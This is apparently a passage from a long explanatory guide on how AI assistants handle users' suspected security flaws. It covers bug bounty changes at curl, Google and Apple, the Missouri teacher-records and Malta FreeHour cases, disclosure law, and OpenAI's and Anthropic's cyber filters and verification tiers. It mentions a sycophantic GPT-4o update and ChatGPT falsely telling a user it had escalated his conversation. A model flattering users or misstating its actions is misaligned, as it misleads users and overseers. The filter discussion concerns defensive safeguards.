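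Other parts of the guide are milder than the "by definition" sentence. They require an assistant to supply "the reproducer or its status", so a report can lack a reproducer, though the developers say that its absence should make people seriously question the report. This milder rule is better, and an assistant that fails to reproduce a bug should tell the user how many times it tried and on what system, and call the flaw unconfirmed. If the code still looks wrong after a second reading, it is worth sending a maintainer a short private message with those facts, without claiming critical severity.

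## Google and Apple: false reports and the true ones behind them

Google and Apple have far more money and staff than curl, yet in 2026 both began turning reports away because people were using AI to send so many poor ones. Google closed part of a reward programme to everyone. Apple limited how many reports one person could have open, and a company with a serious flaw to report reached the limit.

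### Google's pause

Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program has paid people since 2022 for reporting flaws in Google's open-source software, such as the programming language Go. Google first tightened the rules in March 2026, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Some AI-generated reports contained made-up accounts of how an attacker would trigger the flaw, and others described bugs that hardly affected security. In the statement CSO Online quotes, Google asks for "higher-quality proof", which a finder can produce with a model's help, though the article presents the change as a ban on AI-generated submissions.

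Better proof was not enough. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the programme's rules page now reads "we are no longer accepting product vulnerabilities", from 1 October. Product vulnerabilities are flaws in the software itself rather than, say, in how a code repository is configured. Google said on X that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" were not valid.

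Google did not say how many reports were invalid or what it counts as invalid. In April, about 85 per cent of curl's reports did not describe vulnerabilities, though most of these were right about the code. If Google counts plain bugs as invalid, it may have been receiving a similar mix. If it means invented flaws, it was still receiving them in October, although curl had stopped seeing them by spring, perhaps because Google still paid for reports.

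The pause does not affect reports sent before October. Google may still accept reports of some flaws through its Cloud programme. It directs other finders to its remaining bounties or to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. According to SecurityWeek, Google paid a record 17.1 million dollars in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026.

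A user who finds a flaw in Go this winter might conclude that Google doesn't want to hear about it. The assistant should explain that Google has paused a reward scheme, then look for the project's own security contact. If the flaw is serious, it should be careful about recommending the Patch Rewards Program, because patches to open-source projects are normally public.

### The Mac flaw that Apple's limit kept out

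Apple introduced its limit in June 2026. A researcher with too many open reports must wait 30 days or ask for a larger quota, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*, which summarises a *Financial Times* investigation. Apple has not published the limit. It relies mainly on people to check reports but has started using AI to sort them, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026).

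Bynario, a seven-person security company in Milan, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 possible macOS bugs in three weeks. One of them could supposedly give an attacker full control of a Mac, but Apple's limit on reports stopped Bynario from submitting it. Apple contacted the company only because of the newspaper's reporting. Apple says researchers "can easily request an increase to that limit at any time". It is unclear whether Bynario had asked for one.

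Bynario's report of the flaw never entered Apple's queue, so it was not lost there among false reports. Accounts differ on how many reports Bynario had sent before that. Cluley (2026), in *Apple's bug bounty program is drowning in so much AI slop*, describes a burst of more than 50, while 9to5Mac and MacRumors count eight in 2025 and five in 2026. The lower figure is more likely, since a cap on open reports should have stopped a burst of 50 long before it ended.

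Bynario's chief executive, Alfredo Pesoli, estimated that the flaw was worth between 100,000 and 200,000 dollars on the black market. Nobody tested that estimate with a sale, and Bynario benefits if its discoveries sound valuable, because it sells software that finds flaws.

It is also uncertain which flaw the limit blocked. Ticong's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (2026) and TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* identify it as CVE-2026-43760. But Apple fixed that flaw on 27 July, and Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords* says Bynario and others reported it before then. In August, however, the press described Apple as still reviewing the blocked finding. Either Apple made contact well before the story appeared, or the blocked flaw was a different one. Either way, the limit shut out a company that was finding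 real vulnerabilities, since Apple credited Pesoli with two that summer.

Both were in Screen Sharing, the feature that lets someone control a Mac from another computer. Fitzl explains the first in *Inside the screensharingd bugs*. A person can log in with a Mac account or with a VNC password, an older kind of password that does not identify any particular user. The programs that copy files normally ran with the permissions of the account used to log in. With a VNC password there was no such account, so the programs kept root's permissions. Anyone who logged in that way could therefore read any file, or create a file that let them run commands as root.

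An assistant could easily have talked a user out of this finding by pointing out that the attacker needs a password. That requirement makes the flaw less severe, but it is still a vulnerability by CERT/CC's test because it lets an attacker with access to a shared screen take control of the whole system. Apple described the effect only as possible access to "user-sensitive data", which Bynario considered a serious understatement.

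A related flaw, which looked even more harmless, let attackers into Screen Sharing without a password. Pedro Vilaça, an experienced macOS researcher, had found it but had not told Apple, and the July update happened to fix it. He believed the fix was one Apple had listed as preventing a denial of service, meaning that an attacker could stop the program but not get in. Another researcher worked out the cause. When a login message was too long, the code rejected it but returned a leftover zero from an earlier, successful step, which the rest of the program treated as a successful login. An assistant that finds a failure like this should follow the code past the error before calling it a harmless crash.

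On 6 August Apple released an emergency update for a separate login bypass, CVE-2026-65400, and credited Pesoli in *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6.1* (2026). Six days later the Dutch national cyber security centre reported that attackers were using the flaw to take over Macs whose Screen Sharing port was open to the internet and install cryptocurrency-mining software. Calif had meanwhile rebuilt working attacks in hours by comparing Apple's code before and after the fix, so a worried Mac owner needed to install the update at once, regardless of how Apple had learned of the flaw.

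### How programmes filter reports

A vendor may run its bounty itself, as Apple does, or use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Either way, the first filter is usually a scope list, which names the products and kinds of flaw the programme covers. Before the pause, for instance, Google covered the latest versions of software in the public repositories of its own GitHub organisations. A true report about an old version or another company's component may be rejected as out of scope.

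In the submission form, Apple then asks for the behaviour the finder expected and observed, the protection the attack bypassed, and a working exploit or reliable demonstration, with numbered steps at the least. It asks people to avoid "lengthy descriptions generated by AI tools". Only the first *complete* report of a flaw can earn a reward, so a user who submits an incomplete report may lose the reward to someone who took another day to gather the evidence.

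On a bug bounty platform, a triager employed by the platform often reads the report first and tries the steps before the vendor's engineers see them. The triager may handle reports for many unrelated products, so the finder should include even settings an expert would know. The security company Sophos runs its bounty through a platform, partly because it considers disagreements over reproducibility, severity and scope routine. It writes that the ratio of valid to invalid reports has always been fairly low and that AI has made the problem dramatically worse.

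A rejected report gets a label, and a beginner can easily misread it. The names below are HackerOne's.

| Label | Usual meaning | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | The programme already knows about the flaw | Ask whether the earlier report has the same cause, then wait for the fix |
| Informative | The report may be accurate but needs no security fix | Reply only if it left out something an attacker gains |
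| Not applicable | The report is invalid or has no security relevance | Check the version, scope and steps, then correct the error or drop the claim |

A report marked "duplicate" is often correct. On HackerOne, "informative" leaves the user's reputation score unchanged, but "not applicable" lowers it, and programmes can refuse reports from people with low scores. Ticong reports that GitHub also uses researchers' track records to decide how much access they get to its bounty programme at first. These rules keep out people who submit whatever a chatbot produces, but they also put a beginner with one real discovery at a disadvantage.

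Apple's "Target Flags" are fairer to beginners. A flag is a value that Apple places behind one of the system's protections, and someone who breaks that protection and reads the value can submit it as proof. Like the decryption test that Allan Brooks never ran, this proof does not depend on anyone's reputation or on how convincing the explanation sounds. However, flags exist only for some kinds of flaw.

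If someone repeatedly submits unvalidated AI findings or other ineligible reports, Apple may stop processing their reports for 180 days. After more than two such pauses, it may remove them permanently. Even during a pause, Apple still accepts a report that captures the right flag or includes a complete virtual copy of the system in which the attack works.

### Who pays for each mistake

An assistant that encourages a worthless report wastes reviewers' time. Cluley estimates that an Apple engineer could spend hours setting up a test for a flaw that an amateur invented in seconds. Other finders then wait longer or face limits that exist because of such reports. The user may also be worse off, because Apple aims to resolve most reports within 90 days, and a weak one could occupy a place for months and leave no room for a good one. A user with 50 possible findings should therefore confirm them,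 rank them by what an attacker gains, and send the worst first.

If the assistant talks a user out of a true report, the user loses the credit and any reward, but the people who run the software bear most of the risk. Maintainers count and complain about false reports, but a flaw that nobody reported appears in no statistics until an attacker uses it. Even then, nobody is likely to trace it to a chat in which an assistant called it harmless. Developers who train assistants only on maintainers' complaints would therefore make them too dismissive of reports.

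To compare the two mistakes, suppose that a false report takes reviewers 6 hours to refute and a missed flaw takes its victims 600 hours to deal with (both numbers are invented). Sending a report is then worthwhile if it has a better than 1 in 101 chance of being true, so each sender can reasonably decide to report just in case. But if everyone follows this rule, reviewers may get up to a hundred false reports for each true one and spend 600 hours refuting them, which they couldn't keep up for long.

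Suppose the assistant tests each claim first, and the test rejects 90 of those hundred false reports but also rejects a true one 5 per cent of the time. Reviewers save 540 hours and the expected harm from missed flaws is 30 hours, so the test is clearly worth running. But if the flaw could do a hundred times as much damage, the expected harm rises to 3,000 hours, and dropping every claim that fails the test becomes the worse policy. A failed test is therefore a good reason to drop a minor finding. If the suspected flaw could plausibly give an attacker control of a system, the assistant should look for a better test or help the user send a short private report marked as unconfirmed. It has to judge the possible damage by reading the code, because frightened users describe minor bugs as catastrophes too.

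### After a wrongful rejection

A vendor and a finder may disagree about where the trust boundary lies. *Babby's First macOS Security Report* (Hildreth, 2025) describes another problem with Screen Sharing. In High Performance mode, a person sitting at the Mac could take over a remote user's session without logging in. Hildreth considered this a serious oversight, but a vendor might answer that it trusts anyone at the keyboard.

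In a disagreement like this, the assistant should help the user find where the vendor promises the protection in its documentation and ask the vendor whether the promise applies, because more crash logs would not settle the matter. If there is no such promise, the vendor may be right by its own rules, though users might still want to know about the risk.

In other cases a finder should first ask for the reason for the rejection, as OpenSSF advises. The finder should then reply in the original report and answer the stated objection, ideally with a shorter reproducer tested on the current version. Opening a second report or account makes an honest finder look like a spammer. An assistant should also reconsider the claim before helping with an appeal, because most rejections are correct and an appeal takes up more of the reviewers' time.

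Apple accepts comments and attachments on a report at any time. Users have three weeks to ask Apple to reassess a reward decision, but they can rely only on information already in the report unless a longer chain of attacks is involved. They therefore need to supply all the evidence before Apple resolves the issue.

When a quota blocks a report, nobody has judged it yet. Ticong advises the finder to ask for more capacity, explain the urgency and keep a dated record of every step. If the vendor refuses or never answers, the next step is to contact a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

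Publishing the details should come last, because it helps attackers as well as users. Apple also pays no reward if the details are published before a fix is out. Press attention worked for Bynario, but few finders can interest the *Financial Times*. A user who talks to a journalist can say that a vendor is refusing reports but leave out how the attack works.

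## The Missouri teachers' records: a flaw in someone else's live system

A person who suspects a flaw in curl or macOS can usually test it on their own computer. A website runs on its owner's server and often holds strangers' data, so testing it can expose that data and may be a crime. In October 2021 Josh Renaud, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, found a serious flaw in a Missouri state website. He was not a security specialist and had no AI assistant. He was right and reported the flaw carefully, but the governor threatened him with prosecution.

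### What Renaud found

Missouri's education department had a web page where anyone could look up a teacher's credentials. Renaud wanted to collect this public data for a possible story, so he read the page's HTML source, the code a browser uses to display it. He saw the label "Educator SSN" above a nine-digit number, according to KCUR's *Prosecutor found no ‘criminal intent’ by reporter accused of hacking* (2022). It looked like a social security number, which criminals can use to impersonate its owner. The page required no password, and any browser can show a page's source.

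Renaud checked the numbers with teachers he knew. The newspaper also asked Shaji Khan, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, who confirmed the finding and called it "a serious flaw". Khan could examine the page itself, whereas Allan Brooks had nothing that the experts he wrote to could check.

On 12 October the St. Louis Post-Dispatch told the department about the flaw. Renaud described the steps he had taken and promised to hold the story until the numbers were no longer exposed. The department removed the pages that day, and the newspaper published its report the following evening. It had confirmed the flaw with only three educators, and it estimated from state pay records and other data that more than 100,000 numbers were at risk. The state later put the figure at about 620,000 current and former teachers and offered them a year of credit monitoring, according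 to KRCU's *Missouri To Provide 620,000 Teachers With Credit Monitoring* (2021). Krebs on Security (2022) reported that the site had exposed the data since 2011. A finder can therefore badly misjudge the scale of a flaw and still give the owner everything needed to fix it.

### The governor's threat

Department officials at first wanted to thank Renaud, and an FBI agent told them that the incident was "not an actual network intrusion". But on 13 October the Missouri Office of Administration announced in *State of Missouri Addresses Data Vulnerability* that "a hacker" had taken the records of at least three educators and decoded the page's source. The education commissioner wrote to teachers that the finder had "unencrypted" the source.

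This was wrong, because the state had encoded the numbers but never encrypted them. Encoding rewrites data in another format that anyone can reverse, while reversing encryption takes a secret key. Base64, a common encoding, turns 123456789 into `MTIzNDU2Nzg5`, and a free converter turns it back. Khan compared the state to someone who shouts their social security number across a room in Chinese and then accuses everyone who understood of unauthorised access.

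On 14 October Governor Mike Parson announced a criminal investigation. "We will not let this crime against Missouri teachers go unpunished," he said, according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch. He also promised to hold accountable everyone who had helped the reporter, which could have included Khan.

The county prosecutor, Locke Thompson, declined to bring charges on 11 February 2022. In a statement quoted by The Missouri Times, he wrote that there had arguably been a violation, but that a misdemeanour case was not worth the public money. Missouri's law covers anyone who accesses a computer and "intentionally examines information about another person". Thompson told a reporter that this wording was vague enough to cover looking someone up, and that his office had found no criminal intent. In his *Statement by Josh Renaud about Missouri investigation*, Renaud called the decision a relief but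 said it did not repair the harm to him and his family.

### The FreeHour arrests

Three students in Malta fared worse. In October 2022 Michael Debono, Giorgio Grigolo and Luke Bjorn Scerri scanned the software of FreeHour, the country's largest student app, and found vulnerabilities. According to The Malta Independent (2025), Grigolo changed the app to show the company the problem, took a screenshot and soon reversed the change. The students then emailed FreeHour's founder, who went to the police.

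Police arrested the three at their homes and strip-searched them, BusinessNow.mt reported. They faced up to four years in prison. The authorities also charged their lecturer, Mark Joseph Vella, as an accomplice because he had proofread the email, according to The Malta Independent's *Cabinet recommends presidential pardon for students, lecturer charged with hacking* (2025). All four pleaded not guilty. In March 2025 the cabinet recommended a presidential pardon, which they had received by July, nearly three years after the email.

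Renaud read what the server sent to every visitor, while Grigolo altered a system that other students were using. Grigolo took a legal risk for very little extra proof, because FreeHour's developers could have made the same change themselves if the email had explained how. Leaving a system unaltered does not guarantee safety, though, since it did not protect Vella.

### What an assistant can safely suggest

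Suppose a patient opens her appointment on a clinic's website, at an address ending in `id=1041`. She mistypes the number as 1042 and sees a stranger's appointment. She asks an assistant whether the whole database is exposed.

A short script that tried every number from 1 to 5,000 would answer her question, but it would also copy thousands of medical appointments to her computer. If she were testing software on her own machine, this would be good practice, because more results make a reproducer more convincing. Here the one page she has already seen is enough, because the clinic's developers can read their own code and count the exposed records themselves.

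The assistant should therefore tell her to stop there, close the page and try no other numbers. She should not download, change or delete anything, even to prove that she could. She should write down the address, the time with its time zone, what she typed and what kind of information appeared.

She should also keep the stranger's details out of the chat. If Renaud had pasted the page source into a chatbot, he would have sent teachers' social security numbers to another company. She can use invented names and digits instead, because the assistant only needs the structure of the address or the code. If the user has already pasted real data, the assistant should not repeat or decode it.

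If the clinic allows testing, the patient can open two accounts of her own and check whether one can see the other's appointments, which demonstrates the flaw without using a stranger's data. Without permission, even this may be unlawful in some places. If the site runs open-source software, she can often avoid that legal risk by testing a copy installed on her own computer. She should never try an attack that might crash the live site, because a crash would lock out every other patient.

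An assistant that can browse the web should observe the same limits, because the user may be held responsible for what it does. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that an AI agent does not itself do the "accessing" under federal hacking law; a person does. Mike Masnick (2026) notes in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can’t Violate Hacking Law* that it can be hard to tell which person, but a user who asks an assistant to probe a named website is an obvious candidate.

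The assistant can then draft a short message for her to send:

```text
Subject: Patients can see other patients' appointments

On 3 December 2026 at 14:10 UTC I opened my appointment at
clinic.example/appointment?id=1041. I mistyped the number as
1042, and the page showed another patient's name and
appointment.

I closed the page. I opened no other records and kept no copy.

Please confirm that this has reached whoever runs the site.
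If you set up a test record, I can repeat the steps on it.
```

Every sentence in the message has to be true. If she opened five records, she should report five, because the server's logs will probably show it. Honesty also carries a risk. The state based its account of Renaud's "multi-step process" on his own description of his steps, but that description also gave investigators a record of how little he had done.

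### What the law protects

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The U.S. Department of Justice's 2022 *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* describes a policy under which federal prosecutors should not charge someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith, in a way designed to avoid harm, and who uses the results primarily to make such systems or their users safer. Breaking a website's terms of service is also not enough for a charge. Before charging anyone under the Act, prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists.

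The policy still allows charges against someone who enters part of a system they know is off limits. The department's example is reading other users' emails. The patient's typing error does not fit that description, but opening record 1043 to see what happens comes closer, and she would then depend on a prosecutor's view of her motives. Johnson (2026) notes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. If an assistant had explained those facts in a chat and the user carried on, the chat could help prove that knowledge.

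The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy does not affect civil lawsuits or state laws. So it would not have stopped Missouri's investigation, which concerned a state offence. Johnson's October 2026 article mentions no change to the good-faith policy, but the policy is still an instruction to prosecutors, and the Justice Department can revise it without Congress.

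A safe harbour is an owner's published promise not to take legal action against people who test within stated limits. HackerOne, the platform curl uses, introduced a voluntary framework of this kind for research on AI systems in January 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). The promise binds only the organisation that made it. A shop can agree not to sue over tests of its website, but it can't make that promise for the company that handles its payments, or for a prosecutor. Before a user tests anything, the assistant should read the policy with them and check that it names the system they plan to test and allows the method they plan to use.

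In Malta, the government acknowledged that it had no legal framework for ethical hacking when the students contacted FreeHour, according to MaltaToday's *Cabinet recommends pardon for students and lecturer charged with hacking*. It introduced a new policy in September 2024, and the prime minister later said that the government was reviewing the law. But in their December 2025 conference talk, *There is NO WAY we ended up getting arrested for this*, mixy1, Scerri and girogio said they did not expect the computer misuse law to be amended for the foreseeable future. A finder in Malta should therefore not take the students' pardon as permission to do the same. Because laws differ between countries, an assistant should ask which country the user and the system's owner are in, and should not promise that good intentions will protect the user.

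### Who must report under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting vulnerabilities to the authorities, which a user in Europe may have read about. The duty to report does not fall on the person who finds the flaw.

| Who | What they must report | From |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | 11 September 2026 |
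| Open-source stewards, organisations that support open-source projects | The same, to the extent that they are involved with the product | 11 December 2027 |
| Finders | Nothing | – |

The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, describes the web portal that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs for these reports. The portal passes the reports to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT).

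ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* quotes the legal definition of "actively exploited", which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. A reproducer that works on the finder's laptop does not meet that definition. An assistant should therefore never add "attackers are already exploiting this" to make a report sound urgent, because the manufacturer would have to investigate a claim that could start a legal deadline. The email itself does not start the deadline, because the European Commission counts a manufacturer as aware only once an initial assessment has reached reasonable certainty, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026).

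The European Union's *Article 15 Voluntary reporting* (2024) also lets finders report vulnerabilities voluntarily, and the Act provides that reporting does not in itself increase their liability. This does not excuse what they did to find the flaw. Like most of the Act, both provisions apply only from December 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery. The portal also opened without a way to submit voluntary reports. Until that changes, a finder who wants help from a national team has to contact it directly.

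The EU is revising related laws. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, would create a single entry point for the incident reports that several laws require from companies. The Council of the EU was still discussing the package's cybersecurity provisions in June 2026. A separate amendment, in force since August, aligned the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements with the Cyber Resilience Act. In November, ENISA's portal page still listed manufacturers as the only ones required to report for now, but an assistant should check the current rules before it tells a company what to file.

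### When the owner is silent or hostile

If the clinic doesn't reply within a few days, the patient's message may be in a spam folder, so she should first try another route, such as the clinic's data protection officer or a phone call to the office. She should not return to the site to check whether the flaw is still there, because each visit could open another stranger's record.

The patient's next step is to contact her country's national response team. In September 2026, ENISA published contact points for the designated teams in all 27 EU states. A data protection authority may also be able to act when a site exposes personal information. Either is more likely than a stranger to get an answer, and she can send them the message she has already written.

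CERT/CC can help, but it doesn't take every case. It is more likely to take one if the finder has already tried to reach the vendor, or if the flaw affects several vendors. A flaw in one clinic's website is a poor fit. By default, CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, even if the vendor hasn't fixed it. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the flaw is unusually hard to fix.

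That deadline makes sense for software that people install, because they can switch it off or block the attack once they know about the danger. Patients can't repair a clinic's website or remove their records from it. Publishing the address would tell thieves where to look, and the patients could do almost nothing to protect themselves. So the assistant should not put a 45-day ultimatum in a message about a live site that exposes personal data. If the user wants publicity, they can wait until the pages are down, as the *Post-Dispatch* did.

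Mentioning money makes all of this riskier, because even a mild sentence can look like a demand when it comes from a stranger who has just been inside the system. According to BusinessNow.mt, the FreeHour students wrote that they "would also be eligible for a bug bounty, as is industry practice". The Malta Independent described this as asking for a reward. Debono later republished the email, hoping people would stop saying the students had asked for money.

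"Pay me or I publish" is far worse, because it threatens the owner with harm unless they pay, and that can be extortion even if the flaw is real. The US good-faith policy excludes people who look for flaws in order to extort the owners. An assistant should refuse to draft such a message, explain why, and offer to write one without the threat. If the organisation has a published bounty, the user can apply for it under its rules. If it has none, the first report should not mention payment, and the user should never offer to stay silent in return for money.

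A user should talk to a lawyer before testing a system without clear permission, or before publishing against the owner's wishes. They need one immediately if the owner threatens to sue, if the police call, or if they have already copied or changed other people's data. The assistant should then stop helping them explain themselves to the owner. It should advise them to keep their notes and messages and delete nothing until the lawyer has seen it, because deleting files after an accusation can look like destroying evidence. Renaud's newspaper had a lawyer who could answer the state's accusations. The Maltese students got public funding for their lawyer only after a long campaign in the press.

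## OpenAI and Anthropic: what models are told and what filters block

People who receive vulnerability reports want a reproducer, but the user's assistant may be unable to write one because OpenAI and Anthropic run filters that block many requests about attacking software. Both companies still train their assistants to help with a suspected flaw, and their published documents on how models should behave favour honest, careful help for a worried user.

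### How the companies want their models to behave

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty covers what the model does and what it is unsure of, and care includes following professional norms.

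These values are general, so what they require for a claimed critical flaw has to be inferred. An assistant that has only read the code should say that it hasn't run it. The professional norm in this field is coordinated disclosure, so the assistant should send the user to the project's own reporting channel. Human agency means helping people understand and decide for themselves, which is a reason to explain the bug until the user can describe it, as Stenberg wants, before drafting anything for them.

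OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention two more specific changes in August: clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises, and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The first applies to a claim like "I have found a hole that could take down the internet", which is unsupported until somebody tests it. The second applies to cases like Allan Brooks's, in which ChatGPT misstated its capabilities by telling him it had escalated his conversation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October version much like its predecessor in substance. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A report from a frightened user who is half right would be one such case.

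Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's constitution*, a January 2026 text written mainly for Claude to read. It asks Claude to express no more confidence than it has and not to flatter people. A frightened user should therefore get the same assessment as a calm one, in gentler words. When a request could help an attacker, Anthropic wants Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that works best across all of them. Most people who ask whether a function overruns its buffer are programmers, students or worried users, so Claude should answer. Far fewer honest people need a finished attack on a named company's server. If Claude declines, it should tell the user, who can then look for help elsewhere.

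Neither company can guarantee that its models will follow these texts. Anthropic uses the constitution in training but warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an April 2025 OpenAI update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Brooks began his conversation the following month. The replay tests of delusional conversations are therefore a better guide than either document to how a model will respond to users.

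### What the filters stop

The filters are separate programs, called classifiers, that monitor a conversation and can interrupt it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its public models as conservative and says they "block most cyber work". But according to the October version of the company's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone may use the public models to review code, find vulnerabilities in their own source code, fix known problems and sort security alerts. The classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation (checking that an attack works). OpenAI similarly lists threat modelling, secure code review and patching as uses of its models under standard safeguards.

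A reproducer can fall on either side of this line. For a memory error, it may be a malformed file that crashes a program, and an attacker would need much more work to take control of the machine. For a login bypass, the reproducer is already an attack, because the message that proves the flaw also lets the sender in. A filter strict enough to stop the second kind may also stop the first, because the two requests can look similar.

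Most recipients don't require a working exploit. The kernel's developers want code that triggers the bug, and Apple accepts a reliable demonstration instead. The conflict is greatest for serious flaws, where a convincing demonstration matters most. An Anthropic employee sent curl's team a complete packaged environment that let them watch curl's worst flaw in years being exploited. An ordinary Claude user who asked for the same package might have had the request blocked.

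A block can also increase the user's alarm, because someone who already fears they have found a catastrophe may take it as confirmation that the flaw is real. The assistant should explain that the filter responded to the type of request and did not test the flaw. The filter would probably also block a request for an exploit of a function that does not exist.

### Who can get fewer blocks

In February 2026, OpenAI began relaxing its safeguards for people whose identity it had checked, under a programme announced in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company was focusing less on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who uses the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI went further in August, when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*,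 it delayed its Astra model over "critical" cyber capability and three days later released GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse fewer risky requests, to vetted users only.

Both companies now sort verified users into tiers. The table shows what a person applying alone can get, according to Anthropic and OpenAI.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak Trusted Access |
|---|---|---|
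| Tiers | Defense, Red Team, Specialized | Blue, Red |
| Open to individuals | Defense, on a paid plan | Blue, from age 18 |
| Work covered | Includes checking vulnerabilities, malware analysis and incident response | Includes sorting vulnerability reports, malware analysis and testing patches |
| Newest models | Includes Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol keep their standard safeguards |

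The higher tiers are for organisations whose work includes attacking systems with permission. An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. Approval covers independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure, but never denial-of-service attacks or extortion. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data.

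OpenAI's approval does less for someone working alone. An individual with Blue access who switches to GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same safeguards as everyone else, and on the models where Blue makes a difference, the setting is off by default. Neither company promises to end wrongful blocks. If OpenAI blocks clearly defensive work, it asks approved users to send support the exact message and a short description of the task.

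These programmes suit people who do security work regularly. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's filter blocked in the morning and the company approved within three hours. In its view, the block was right, but approval depended on public evidence such as published articles, CVEs and conference talks, which someone who has just found their first flaw doesn't have. That was in spring, and Anthropic's current instructions for individuals don't ask for such evidence. Still, a user with a single finding can usually send a good report without applying, and the maintainers can build a stronger demonstration if they need one.

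### Whether the restrictions are worth their cost

The main argument for restricting models is that repairing a flaw takes largely the same skills as exploiting it. Anthropic (2026) warns that state-sponsored attackers have spent years gaining footholds in critical systems while defenders lack resources. OpenAI's kernel project produced hundreds of working exploits, which gives some idea of what unrestricted models could add to this threat. Attackers were using the Mac Screen Sharing flaw within days of Apple's August fix, and a public tool that turned fixes into attacks on request could give users even less time to update.

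The user's explanation does not help much in judging their intent, because an attacker can describe the same worries as an honest user. If a model made exceptions for alarmed users, an attacker could get one by pretending to be alarmed.

Defenders object that the restrictions fall mainly on them. Security companies argue that criminal groups don't face the same limits, SecurityBrief US reports. "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI," said Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode, which had verified access by then and so had an interest in praising the programme. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a security practitioner's article, compares verification to a bank's checks on its customers, which flag anyone whose behaviour departs from a normal pattern. This is a real problem for security researchers, whose routine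 commands would look abnormal from most users. The article also questions whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from lawsuits.

It is unclear how often the filters block honest people. Anthropic says it is working to reduce false positives but gives no rate, and we can't estimate one from complaints, because people whose requests succeed have little reason to write about it. Even with an accurate filter, most of the people blocked could be honest. As an invented example, suppose that one in a hundred people asking for an exploit is an attacker, and that the filter stops 90 per cent of attackers and 10 per cent of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people, it would stop 90 attackers and 990 honest users. That could still be worthwhile if each attacker would do great damage and the honest users have another way to make their case.

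For someone reporting a single flaw, they usually do, as long as the filter allows simple tests. If it blocks those too, maintainers receive more untested reports. OpenAI and Anthropic could help settle the argument by publishing how often reviewers overturn a block, with separate figures for crash tests and for finished exploits.

### What an assistant can do without an exploit

An assistant can still do most of the checking. It can check whether the reported code exists in the current version, which would have shown that the HTTP/3 report sent to curl was fabricated. It can trace where the suspicious input comes from and explain which trust boundary it crosses, if any. It can also read the project's threat model and find the right contact.

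It can often write a harmless test as well. Take the function `read_report` from the start, which should open files in only one folder. To show that it can leave the folder, nobody has to read a password file. The user can put a file containing the word "canary" in the folder above, on their own computer, and run this:

```python
# Before the test, create /srv/canary.txt
# containing the word "canary".
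def test_read_report_stays_in_its_folder():
    try:
        text = read_report("../canary.txt")
    except ValueError:   # a repaired version refuses
        return
    assert "canary" not in text
```

The test fails while the flaw exists and passes once the function refuses the odd file name. The maintainers can keep it to make sure the mistake doesn't return. The assistant still has to work out from the rest of the program who can choose the file name.

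For a suspected memory error, running AddressSanitizer shows the maintainers where the error happens without showing anyone how to take over the machine.

If a filter stops even this, the assistant should tell the user what it couldn't do. It should not help them disguise the request, since that would defeat the safeguard and could lead to an honest user losing their account. The user's report can still give the exact lines, the sequence of events that would cause the fault, and a statement such as "I have not run this." The kernel's rules allow this. A project that requires a reproducer may close the report, and the user can then apply for verified access or ask a coordinator for help.

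### How the companies report flaws their own models find

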